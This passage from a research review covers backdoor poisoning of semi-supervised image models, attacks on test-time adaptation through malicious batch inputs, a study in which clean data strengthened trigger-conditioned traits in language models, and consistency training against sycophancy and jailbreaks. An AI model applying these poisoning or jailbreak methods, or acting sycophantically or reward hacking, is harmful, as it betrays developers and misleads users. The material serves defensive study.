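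They tested five learning methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, usually poisoning 0.2% of the training data (100 images for CIFAR-10). In 14 of 18 combinations, the model assigned more than 80% of test images with the trigger to the target class. In the other four, all on SVHN or STL-10, the figure was between 50% and 57%. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points, and for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 it rose from 91.1% to 93.5%.

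The attacker has limited control over pseudo-labels. Earlier backdoor attacks mostly failed in these tests, either because the distortions used in training hid the trigger or because the model did not give the poisoned images the label the attacker intended. Attacks also became less effective as the poisoned share of the data approached 0.5%, because the model gave some poisoned images other labels, which connected the trigger to several classes.

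Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied how the content of poisoned images affects their labels. Slightly altered images mostly kept their true class, while heavily altered ones received labels spread across other classes. Their attacks on FixMatch, trained on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, reached an average success rate of up to 96.9%. They used conspicuous triggers to measure the worst case.

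All three studies used small networks and learning methods that are several years old, so their success rates may not apply to current systems. The risk also exists without pseudo-labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies it in models that sort images into groups without any labels.

### Why defences that group samples by label fail

Many backdoor defences look for samples that do not fit their labels, such as a frog labelled "cat". According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), these checks can expose mislabelled poison, but correctly labelled poison is far harder to detect.

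In an unlabelled pool, the trainer would have to group images by pseudo-label, which would put a horse with a faint pattern among the other horses. People labelled only a few other images, so their labels cannot reveal a mismatch. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacked semi-supervised models show neither the separate clusters nor the unusual losses that expose a backdoor in supervised training.

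Anti-backdoor learning relies on differences in loss between poisoned and clean images, but the heavy distortions in semi-supervised training keep the loss on poisoned images about as high as on clean ones. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 89.3% with this defence and 88.1% without it. Moving suspicious images to the unlabelled pool doesn't help either, because this attack works through unlabelled data.

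A defender can fine-tune the finished model on clean labelled images without finding the poison, but needs enough labels for this to work. Fine-tuning on only the original labelled set reduced attack success from 88.1% to 81.5%. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) used additional clean labelled images, and attack success fell from 97.5% to 3.6%, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. The extra labels probably explain most of the difference between the two results.

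### Defences for unlabelled pools

Carlini proposed detecting poisoned images by watching how predictions change during training. The prediction for an ordinary image is influenced by many other images, but in a poisoned series each prediction mainly follows those of its neighbours. In his tests, this difference separated all the poisoned images from the clean ones. When an attack had failed to change the target's label, the defence also flagged 0.1% of the clean images, and removing them had no significant effect on accuracy. The defence requires training twice, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it. It may also miss the backdoor attack above, which doesn't use such a series.

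The method in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* tries to stop the model from learning the trigger, without identifying poisoned images. It has three parts:

- Blurring every image weakens triggers made of fine detail.
- Early in training, the model learns which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to. Linking a trigger to one class is easy, but using it to rule out all the others is harder.
- Later, the method blends unlabelled images with labelled ones and gives most of the weight to the labelled image's class. The trigger then appears with many different labels.

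The table shows FixMatch's clean accuracy, then attack success, against the attack from Shejwalkar and colleagues.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 93.8% | 71.1% / 91.8% |
| Blurring only | 92.6% / 8.9% | 59.4% / 11.2% |
| Ruling out classes only | 86.4% / 1.2% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Blending only | 93.9% / 26.7% | 70.4% / 53.8% |
| Blurring and ruling out classes | 84.1% / 0.4% | 51.3% / 0.3% |
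| All three | 93.4% / 2.5% | 65.4% / 3.2% |

Blurring and ruling out classes provide most of the protection but interfere with pseudo-labelling, and blending recovers much of the lost accuracy. Across datasets and attacks, the full method reduced average attack success from 84.7% to 1.8%. It sacrificed little or no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, but FixMatch lost 5.7 points on CIFAR-100, despite the claim in Wang and colleagues' summary that the method does not sacrifice clean accuracy.

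UPure, a defence from Lee, Kao and colleagues, adds noise to the finest detail in each unlabelled image before training. With FixMatch, it reduced attack success to zero on all four datasets and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.8 points. Results were similar with UDA and FlexMatch on every dataset except CIFAR-100, but UPure worked less well with MixMatch and ReMixMatch. ReMixMatch's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.6% to 61.8%, and on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded 29.6% of the time.

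Both UPure and blurring rely on the trigger consisting of fine detail, so these results are little evidence of how well they work against other triggers. Ruling out classes does not depend on the trigger's appearance, but used alone it lowered clean accuracy by almost eight points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100.

A trainer may also receive an image encoder already trained without labels on unchecked data. *DEFUSE* (2026) looks for triggers in the inputs to such an encoder by reconstructing each image from the encoder's internal representation and checking whether the content still matches the original.

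### Malicious inputs during deployment

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. These inputs often come from several users, one of whom may be an attacker. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that malicious inputs can change the model's answers for other inputs in the same batch.

Malicious images can change a model's predictions on other images through the normalisation layers, because many adaptation methods recompute the mean and variance used in these layers from the current batch. Suppose an internal value has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 on ordinary images. An image with a value of 3 is then rescaled to (3 − 1)/1 = 2. If 5% of the batch is malicious images with a mean of 11 and the same variance, the batch mean rises to 1.5 and the variance to 5.75. The same untouched image is now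 rescaled to (3 − 1.5)/√5.75 = 0.63. An attacker can choose images that shift many such values at once in a harmful direction. The malicious images can also affect the model's parameters, because the model trains on them.

On ImageNet-C, when 5% of the inputs were malicious, the attack made the model give a chosen wrong answer for a chosen image more than 92% of the time, without altering that image. However, the attacker in these tests knew the model's parameters and could see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might.

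Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, study a less informed attacker, who knows the original model but not the adaptation method or the other users' inputs. Earlier attacks could make one answer suspiciously common, which an operator can notice without labels. The new attack mainly affects inputs with a trigger and keeps the overall mix of answers close to normal. It succeeded about 90% of the time, so an attacker can create something like a backdoor without access to the training data. The malicious inputs still have to be in the same batch as the images under attack.

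*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, in which separate clients adapt their own versions of a model.

Wu and colleagues suggest starting from an adversarially trained model and combining the batch statistics with the training statistics, which the attacker can't change. *MedBN* (2024) presents an adaptation method meant to stay accurate when part of a batch is malicious, even if the attacker knows the defence. A more complete solution is to adapt the model to each input separately and then reset it, as one version of MEMO does, so that other users' inputs have no influence. However, Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse than those that use a whole batch.

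### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large amount of clean data can strengthen the effect of a few poisoned samples rather than dilute it. Their training samples come with answers, so this is not semi-supervised learning, but the result matters to anyone who mixes data from different suppliers.

In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 samples, none containing German words. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on these samples. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data to a student that starts from the same model, but this student never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000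 number lists to the training data, written by the ordinary model for users with other names or none, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned samples alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned samples raised the rate of German answers to at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 samples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all or none were.

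The effect also appeared in other settings:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names for a user called Michael | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that exploit a grading rule, with a prompt that asks for this | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
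| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled "7" | Classifies other digits with the patch as "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The rise in misaligned answers is smaller than the other two, and its figures are the highest rate from each run. Before fine-tuning, 4.3% of the model's answers to the same prompts were misaligned. The digit experiment used a small image classifier, so the effect is not limited to language models.

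In the poisoned samples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model could connect German with either. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training favours the task because it is more prominent and connecting German with it takes a smaller parameter change. This would explain why the German never appears in ordinary conversation, which doesn't contain the task. The clean samples contain the task without the German, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German.

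They express this as a regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

*L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

Here *n* is the number of poisoned samples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 3% when there are 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean samples raises *L* to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 3%.

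The experiments mostly agree with the formula. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced German answers to zero, and so did removing the names. In the misalignment experiment, however, general instructions still raised the rate to 9.7%. The formula also fails to explain why Gemma-3-4b, another small model, learned the German trait from 50,000 poisoned samples without any clean ones.

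Clean data can still weaken the effect of poisoned data. In an earlier study of number lists, a trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. In another study, however, about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. The proportion of clean data is therefore a poor measure of safety. Safety depends on whether the clean samples break the link between the trigger and the behaviour. The blending step in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* does this by pairing the trigger with other labels. Clean samples without the trigger leave the link intact and can make it easier to learn.

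A developer who tests a supplier's data by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears only after mixing. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source, such as templates and tags, before combining datasets, but they have not tested this. Their language experiments used two small models, mostly fine-tuned by training only small added modules, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in larger models or in pretraining.

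## Updating a deployed model on unlabelled inputs

Self-training on a fixed pool of shifted inputs takes place before deployment, so the trainer can still test the result. Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use. Each batch of inputs arrives unlabelled and already shifted, and the model processes it only once.

### One round of adaptation

*Tent* (2020) introduced the method that most later work builds on. One round works as follows:

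1. A batch of unlabelled inputs arrives, such as 64 photographs taken in fog.
2. Each normalisation layer measures the mean and variance of this batch and uses them instead of the averages stored during training.
3. The model classifies the photographs and computes the average entropy of its predictions.
4. It changes the scales and offsets in its normalisation layers slightly, in the direction that lowers this entropy. All other parameters stay frozen.
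5. The next batch arrives and meets the changed model.

The new mean and variance have no lasting effect, because the next batch replaces them. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, a 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10-C, ran a stream of 256 batches without resets. When only the mean and variance were updated, accuracy under Gaussian noise was 72.46% both when the noise first appeared and when it returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. Changes to the scales and offsets, by contrast, accumulate from batch to batch.

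The entropy of one prediction is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to class *k*. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Lowering the entropy makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts, so the method assumes that confident predictions tend to be right.

The assumption is reasonable for mild shifts, which often lower a model's confidence without changing its answer, as Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) note in *WISE-ATTA*. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on a clear photograph of a cat and 0.70 on a foggy one, raising the 0.70 undoes some of the damage. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.70 on the foggy photograph, raising that probability strengthens the mistake. The image may still end up with the right label, because the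 update changes scales and offsets that all images share, and a change that suits the other foggy cats can move this one back across the decision boundary.

The second step can also fail. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify three conditions that distort the batch statistics: small batches, batches that mix several kinds of shift, and batches in which some classes are far more common than others. If every photograph in a batch shows a dog, for example, the batch mean includes whatever dogs have in common, and subtracting it removes part of the evidence that they are dogs. Layers that normalise each image separately avoid this problem, and Niu and colleagues found them more stable. But models with such layers can still collapse, giving every input the same label, especially when the shift is severe.

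### Prediction collapse

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to a skew in the model's predictions that exists before adaptation begins. In a trained network, images of one class form a cluster in the internal representation, and the last layer draws boundaries between the clusters. A shift in the inputs moves the clusters, but the boundaries stay fixed because Tent does not update the last layer. Some clusters cross a boundary and merge with their neighbours, so the model predicts some classes too often and others too rarely. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, measured a similar drift on ImageNet-C. As the corruption grew more severe, the representations of misclassified images moved further from their true class relative to the predicted class.

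Nielen and colleagues compared the share of images that a model assigned to one class before and after entropy minimisation. The first two rows give results on the Camelyon17 tissue images for a model trained at hospital 2.

| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| To hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
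| Moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, the model's predictions were moderately skewed, and adaptation nearly removed the skew. At hospital 5, the skew was larger. Before adaptation, the model labelled 85.0% of samples normal when only 49.6% were, so at least 35% of its predictions had to be wrong. About 36% were wrong in total, so nearly all its mistakes were tumours labelled normal. After adaptation, it labelled every sample normal and missed every tumour. The foggy images were classified as geysers, probably because steam looks like fog.

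Entropy minimisation amplifies the skew because images with similar representations receive similar updates, so whole groups move together. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple model of segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel as object or background. The model gives each pixel a score *z*, and the probability that the pixel belongs to the object is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose 85 pixels have a score of −0.6 and 15 have a score of +0.6, so the model is 65% confident in every pixel. Adaptation can change only *b*, a number added to every score.

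Lowering *b* makes the model more confident about the 85 background pixels and less confident about the 15 object pixels. This reduces the average entropy, so the update lowers *b*. Once *b* falls below −0.6, the model labels every pixel as background, and lowering *b* further makes it more confident about all of them. Wang and colleagues prove that every pixel always ends up with the larger group's label, whatever the step size and however small the majority, as long as the initial confidence is at most about 68%.

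Collapse is also hard to undo. In the two-class case, entropy minimisation pushes a score with strength *p*(1 − *p*) · |ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))|, where *p* is the predicted probability. This is 0.20 at *p* = 0.9 but only 0.007 at *p* = 0.999, so the update barely changes the score of a very confident wrong prediction.

Real networks do not shift every output by the same amount, and an uneven split does not always lead to collapse. Still, updating did worse in the experiments where the split was more uneven. On images of skin lesions, where most pixels are usually background, updating the normalisation layers lowered the overlap between predicted and true lesions from 0.486 to 0.427 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the text prompts that describe the two classes left an overlap of 0.006. On a less uneven set of photographs, updating the normalisation layers helped.

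### Giving each predicted class equal weight

Nielen and colleagues correct the skew by changing how much each image counts. Their loss is the average of

*H*(*x*) / (*K* · *P*(*ŷ*))

where *K* is the number of classes, *ŷ* is the predicted class of image *x*, and *P*(*ŷ*) is the share of recent predictions that went to this class. At hospital 5, each patch predicted normal gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and each patch predicted tumour gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. The normal group then contributes 0.85 × 0.59 = 0.5 to the loss and the tumour group 0.15 × 3.33 = 0.5, so neither dominates.

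The method estimates *P* with a running average. After each batch, the new estimate is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the shares in the batch. The running average is essential with 1,000 classes, because a batch of 64 images leaves most classes out.

Averaged across all pairs of hospitals, a ResNet-50 had a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the separate classes) of 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the correction. Although Tent raised the average slightly, its balanced accuracy collapsed to about 50% on many pairs. The correction prevented all of these collapses.

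Much of the gain seems to come from moving the cut-off between the classes. AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, rose only from 0.970 before adaptation to 0.988 with the correction. Across four medical datasets, the correction improved balanced accuracy by 4.2 points on average but AUROC by only 0.002.

Equal weights do not guarantee stability either. In the simple segmentation model, they remove the initial push towards the larger group. But if *b* falls slightly below zero, the predictions for background pixels become more confident, entropy minimisation pushes them harder than those for object pixels, and *b* falls further. Wang and colleagues therefore replace entropy minimisation with a cross-entropy loss. They take the most confident fifth of the pixels in each predicted class, treat the predictions as labels, and weight both classes equally. In their model, this loss pulls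 *b* back to zero if the chosen labels are correct.

### When the true classes are unequal

The correction responds to any skew in the predictions, including a correct one. Suppose 95% of the patches are normal and the model predicts that share correctly. The weights are then 0.53 for normal and 10 for tumour, so each patch predicted tumour counts 19 times as much as one predicted normal. The loss still pushes the prediction for each patch towards its current label, so the model is not forced to predict equal shares. But the update now depends heavily on the few patches predicted tumour, including any normal patches that the model has mistaken for tumour.

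A test on ImageNet-C shows how this can go wrong. The classes arrived either in random order or in batches that each contained mostly one class. When one class fills a batch, the correction reduces that class's weight even if every prediction is right. Raising the decay from 0.9 to 0.99 weakens this effect because the running average then covers roughly ten times as many batches. The figures are accuracies at the highest corruption severity.

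| Method | ResNet-50, random order | ResNet-50, class by class | Vision transformer, random order | Vision transformer, class by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 32.2% | 30.3% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| Correction, decay 0.9 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 64.4% | 42.2% |
| Correction, decay 0.99 | 49.7% | 46.8% | 64.9% | 56.2% |

With the default decay of 0.9, the transformer lost almost all the benefit of adaptation when the classes came one at a time, and did 11 points worse than with Tent.

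The correction worked better when some classes were rarer than others in the whole stream. In that test, it raised the transformer's balanced accuracy from 39.8% to 54.0%, compared with 45.7% for Tent. On brain scans, where the most common tumour type outnumbered the rarest by up to 28 to 1, the correction made little difference, but the models were poor to begin with.

Balanced accuracy can also rise here even when adaptation causes many more false alarms. Suppose that 95% of patches are normal, and adaptation raises the share of tumours detected from 60% to 80% but lowers accuracy on normal patches from 98% to 90%. Balanced accuracy rises from 79% to 85%, while ordinary accuracy falls from 96% to under 90%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm.

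### What unlabelled inputs cannot determine

Even without collapse, low entropy does not mean the model's labels are correct. A model that labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat" has the same entropy as an equally confident model that labels them all correctly.

In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme version of this in practice. They adapted the same model to blurred ImageNet images, one image at a time, in five runs that differed only in random seed. The final entropies were nearly identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, 34.6%.

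One remedy is to adapt three copies of the normalisation parameters, use a penalty to keep the copies different, and average their predictions. Over all 15 corruptions, this raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 60.6% to 63.1%. Averaging three copies without the penalty gave 61.9%, so about half the gain came from averaging alone. Three copies take about three times as much computation as one.

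Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that no method can always avoid the problem. Their example has three types of input and a yes-or-no question. The original and adapted models disagree on the first two types:

| Input type | Share of inputs | Original answer | Adapted answer | "Yes" is correct in world A | "Yes" is correct in world B |
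|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Yes | No | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | No | Yes | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 30% | No | No | 18.75% | 6.25% |

In world A, the original model is wrong on 56% of inputs and the adapted one on 25%. In world B, the original is wrong on 21% and the adapted one on 53%. The inputs are the same in both worlds, so their entropy and every other unlabelled measure are also the same. If the two worlds are equally likely, any rule for choosing between the models picks the worse one at least half the time, no matter how much unlabelled data is available.

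In less extreme cases, the outcome depends on what the method measures. Suppose each input is a single number, the two classes are centred on −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model separates them with a threshold at zero. An adaptation method moves the threshold to the mean of the new inputs, much as a normalisation layer subtracts the batch mean. The table gives the error rates for two changes that both raise the mean from 0 to 1.

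| What changed | Threshold left at 0 | Threshold moved to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs moved up by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Positive inputs rose from half to three quarters | 2.3% | 11.9% |

In the second case, the threshold should have moved down slightly, because positive inputs are now more common. The full distribution of the inputs would distinguish the two cases, but the mean alone does not.

Adapting to a small shift can do harm even when all the inputs have shifted, because a mean estimated from *n* inputs contains random error. Jhawar and Wang prove that adaptation helps only if the shift exceeds a critical size. For large batches this is approximately √(*μ*² + *σ*²)/√*n*, where *μ* is the distance of each class centre from zero and *σ* is the standard deviation. In the example above, with a batch of 64, the model does better without adaptation if the shift is below about 0.28.

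### Safeguards

One group of safeguards restricts which inputs the model learns from. EATA updates the model only on inputs whose prediction entropy is below a fixed threshold (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023), because its developers found that adapting to very uncertain inputs can lower accuracy (*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, 2024). Nielen and colleagues explain that these inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where a shift has pushed many images onto the wrong side, and that removing them helps the merged clusters separate. However, filtering discards inputs that may carry the most information about the shift, and it keeps inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

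EATA also adds a loss term that penalises changes to each parameter in proportion to its importance for the original task, so the model adapts mainly through less important parameters.

SAR, developed by Niu and colleagues, combines filtering with a search for flat minima. It minimises

max *H*(*x*; *θ* + *e*)

where *θ* stands for the parameters and the maximum is over all small changes *e* to them. A solution counts as good only if the entropy stays low when the parameters change a little, so one bad update should do less harm. Niu and colleagues had noticed that gradients grow sharply just before a collapse, and they concluded that a few inputs with large gradients cause it.

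To test this explanation, Nielen and colleagues ranked inputs by the size of their gradients before the first update and adapted the model to different parts of the ranking. The inputs with the largest gradients did no more harm than the others, so they regard large gradients as a symptom of collapse. However, because the ranking uses only these initial gradients, inputs that become harmful later would not stand out in it. In their medical tests with a ResNet, SAR avoided collapse on three of four datasets by hardly adapting the model, and left balanced accuracy unchanged.

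SAR², a later version of SAR, also penalises representations that are biased towards one class or contain redundant features. On a continuous stream with imbalanced classes, a ResNet-50 was 21.9 points more accurate with SAR² than with SAR.

Other methods use an earlier version of the model to guide or correct updates. CoTTA takes its training targets from a copy of the model that changes more slowly, and restores some parameters to their original values during adaptation. ROID repeatedly averages the adapted parameters with the original ones. It did well in the usual ImageNet-C test, but when images arrived one at a time its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing. RDumb resets the whole model to its original parameters at regular intervals. This limits how long damage can build up, but also discards anything useful the model has learned.

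Huzaifa and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. They ran the model through all 15 corruptions in two tests, one without resets and one with a reset whenever the corruption changed. The figures are average error rates. ETA is EATA without the penalty on drift.

| Method | Main safeguard | No resets | Reset at each new corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | None | 70.9% | 56.9% |
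| CoTTA | Slow teacher and partial restoration | 69.8% | 61.5% |
| SAR | Filtering and flat minima | 60.7% | 56.2% |
| ETA | Filtering | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| WISE-ATTA | One label per batch | 53.3% | 51.6% |

Resets lowered Tent's average error by 14 points, more than filtering and flat minima together did without resets. On the last corruption, JPEG compression, Tent's error was 74.9% after adapting to the other 14 corruptions and 47.6% after a reset. However, on the second corruption, which was a kind of noise like the first, the error was lower without a reset (63.9%) than with one (69.0%), presumably because the model had just adapted to similar noise.

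These resets relied on knowing when the corruption changed, which is information that isn't available in deployment. RDumb resets on a fixed schedule and so doesn't need this information, but some of its resets will come too late and others will interrupt useful adaptation.

### Asking for a few labels

Active test-time adaptation allows the model to request the correct answer for a few inputs. Most such methods request labels in every batch, which becomes expensive in a long deployment. WISE-ATTA also decides which batches deserve one:

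1. Count the images in the batch on which the model is confident.
2. Compare this count with those of recent batches, and request a label if it is among the highest. With a budget of one label per five batches, this means roughly the top fifth.
3. Choose the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing average of the model.
4. Add the cross-entropy on this image to the usual entropy loss.

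Huzaifa and colleagues choose confident batches, even though labels are most informative where the model is wrong, because they reason that one correction is more likely to have a lasting effect when adaptation is otherwise going well. The method relaxes the requirement in the second step if it has used fewer labels than planned, and tightens it if it has used more.

A few labels can help considerably. On ImageNet-R, a set of art, cartoons and similar images, one label for every five batches of 64 images lowered a ResNet-50's error from 58.0% to 53.9%. The ImageNet-C results suggest that labels matter most on long streams. With one label per batch, the error was 3.6 points lower than ETA's without resets but only 0.4 points lower with resets.

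All the active methods did much worse when labels came late, which is a serious limitation if the labels come from a busy radiologist. The tests also assume that each batch contains mainly one kind of shift.

### Long streams and forgetting

Average accuracy over a whole stream can hide a late collapse. If a two-class model is right on 80% of the first 9,000 images and 50% of the last 1,000, its average is still 77%. Nielen and colleagues therefore set aside a fifth of each medical target dataset and test the model on it after adaptation ends. This better measures the model that would remain in use, though only after a stream of limited length.

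*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can deteriorate over a long stream of inputs. In error accumulation, mistakes in early updates lead to worse predictions, which lead to worse updates. In catastrophic forgetting, the model loses abilities it had before deployment. For example, a model that has adapted to weeks of fog may classify foggy images well but do worse on clear images than it did before.

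The comparisons by Nielen and colleagues and by Huzaifa and colleagues measure accuracy on shifted images, so they do not show how much accuracy the models lost on clean ones. The best evidence of that loss comes from the experiments described earlier, in which Rusak and colleagues measured a drop of more than four points in clean accuracy. They had reset the normalisation statistics, so the drop came from the changed scales and offsets.

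Undoing the adaptation is easy, because storing the original scales and offsets takes little memory. Noticing that clean inputs have returned is harder. A team could run the unadapted model alongside the adapted one and compare their answers, but without labels it could not tell which model is right when they disagree.

### Choosing a method and its settings without labels

The results above depend heavily on settings such as the step size, the batch size and the decay of a running average. In the AcTTA tests described earlier, bad settings made Tent fail almost completely. Researchers can use labels to find good settings on a benchmark, but a deployed system has no labels to use. The five runs by Shamsi and colleagues suggest that picking the settings with the lowest final entropy would be unreliable.

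Several methods estimate accuracy in other ways. AETTA, for example, classifies each input several times with random parts of the network switched off and uses the disagreement between the answers to estimate the error rate after adaptation. Another approach is to predict which method will work before running any of them. Jhawar and Wang trained selectors to do this, choosing between no adaptation, Tent and three other methods. The table shows how many percentage points of error each selector added, on average, compared with the best choice for each stream. DomainNet contains photographs, sketches and other styles of image.

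| Basis for the choice | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| Entropy before adaptation | 4.14 | 4.89 |
| Detailed output statistics, ignoring order | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Changes in the outputs along the stream | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On DomainNet, choosing the adaptation method by entropy was worse than never adapting. When Jhawar and Wang reordered the same images so that similar ones arrived together, a change that a selector cannot detect if it ignores order, the best method changed in 157 of 270 cases on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet.

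However, information about order does not always help. On CIFAR-100-C streams with randomly varying structure, the order-aware selector increased error by 0.34 points, and a selector based on the geometry of the model's representations increased it by 0.21. All these selectors learned from labelled simulated streams. They need no labels during deployment, but how well they choose depends on how closely the simulated streams match the real one.

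## Language models trained on altered or unlabelled prompts

A small change to a prompt can alter a language model's answer, much as noise can alter the classification of a photograph. If a user mentions a wrong belief, the model may agree with it, a failure called sycophancy. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the same request is put inside a role-play or a story. A prompt that gets around a refusal this way is called a jailbreak. The model often behaves well on the plain request.

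Consistency training uses that good behaviour as the target. The trainer pairs a clean prompt with an altered version, records the model's own answer to the clean prompt, and trains the model to give the same answer to the altered one, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. As in robust self-training, the trainer makes the alteration and still has the original prompt.

### A worked example

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?" with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. The altered prompt adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the same question.

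Suppose the model answers the clean prompt with "The answer is B". Training on the altered prompt then minimises

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | altered prompt, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

where *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in that answer. Given the altered prompt, the model might assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99 to "The", "answer" and "is", but only 0.30 to "B". The four tokens add 0.11, 0.01, 0.01 and 1.20 to the loss, for a total of 1.33. Nearly all of it comes from the one token that the user's opinion affected. If training raises the probability of "B" to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.18.

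The loss contains no information about arithmetic, so if the model had answered the clean prompt with "A", the same procedure would have trained it to say that 2 + 2 is 5.

### Matching the answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on prompts with one kind of misleading cue and tested it on nine kinds across seven question-answering tasks. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with the same cue. It also fell with cues that were absent from training, but by much less, 37% on average.

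### Matching internal activations

Irpan and colleagues compared this method with one that matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers. As a transformer reads a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. Their loss is the average of

‖*h*(altered prompt) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and matching tokens, where *h* is the residual stream of the model in training and *h*₀ is that of the original model. FARE applies the same idea to images. The prompts differ in length, so the method compares only the text that they share at the end. In the example above, that is the question and its options.

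Before training, they tested whether activations matter by copying those from the clean prompt into the model while it read the altered one. With the copied activations, Gemma 2 2B, a small model, resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations of a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

For sycophancy, they trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and tested on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. For jailbreaks, they used 830 to 1,330 harmful requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in altered form. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two columns of figures come from models trained against sycophancy, and the last two from models trained against jailbreaks.

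| Training | Resists wrong suggestions | MMLU accuracy | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Matching the answer | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
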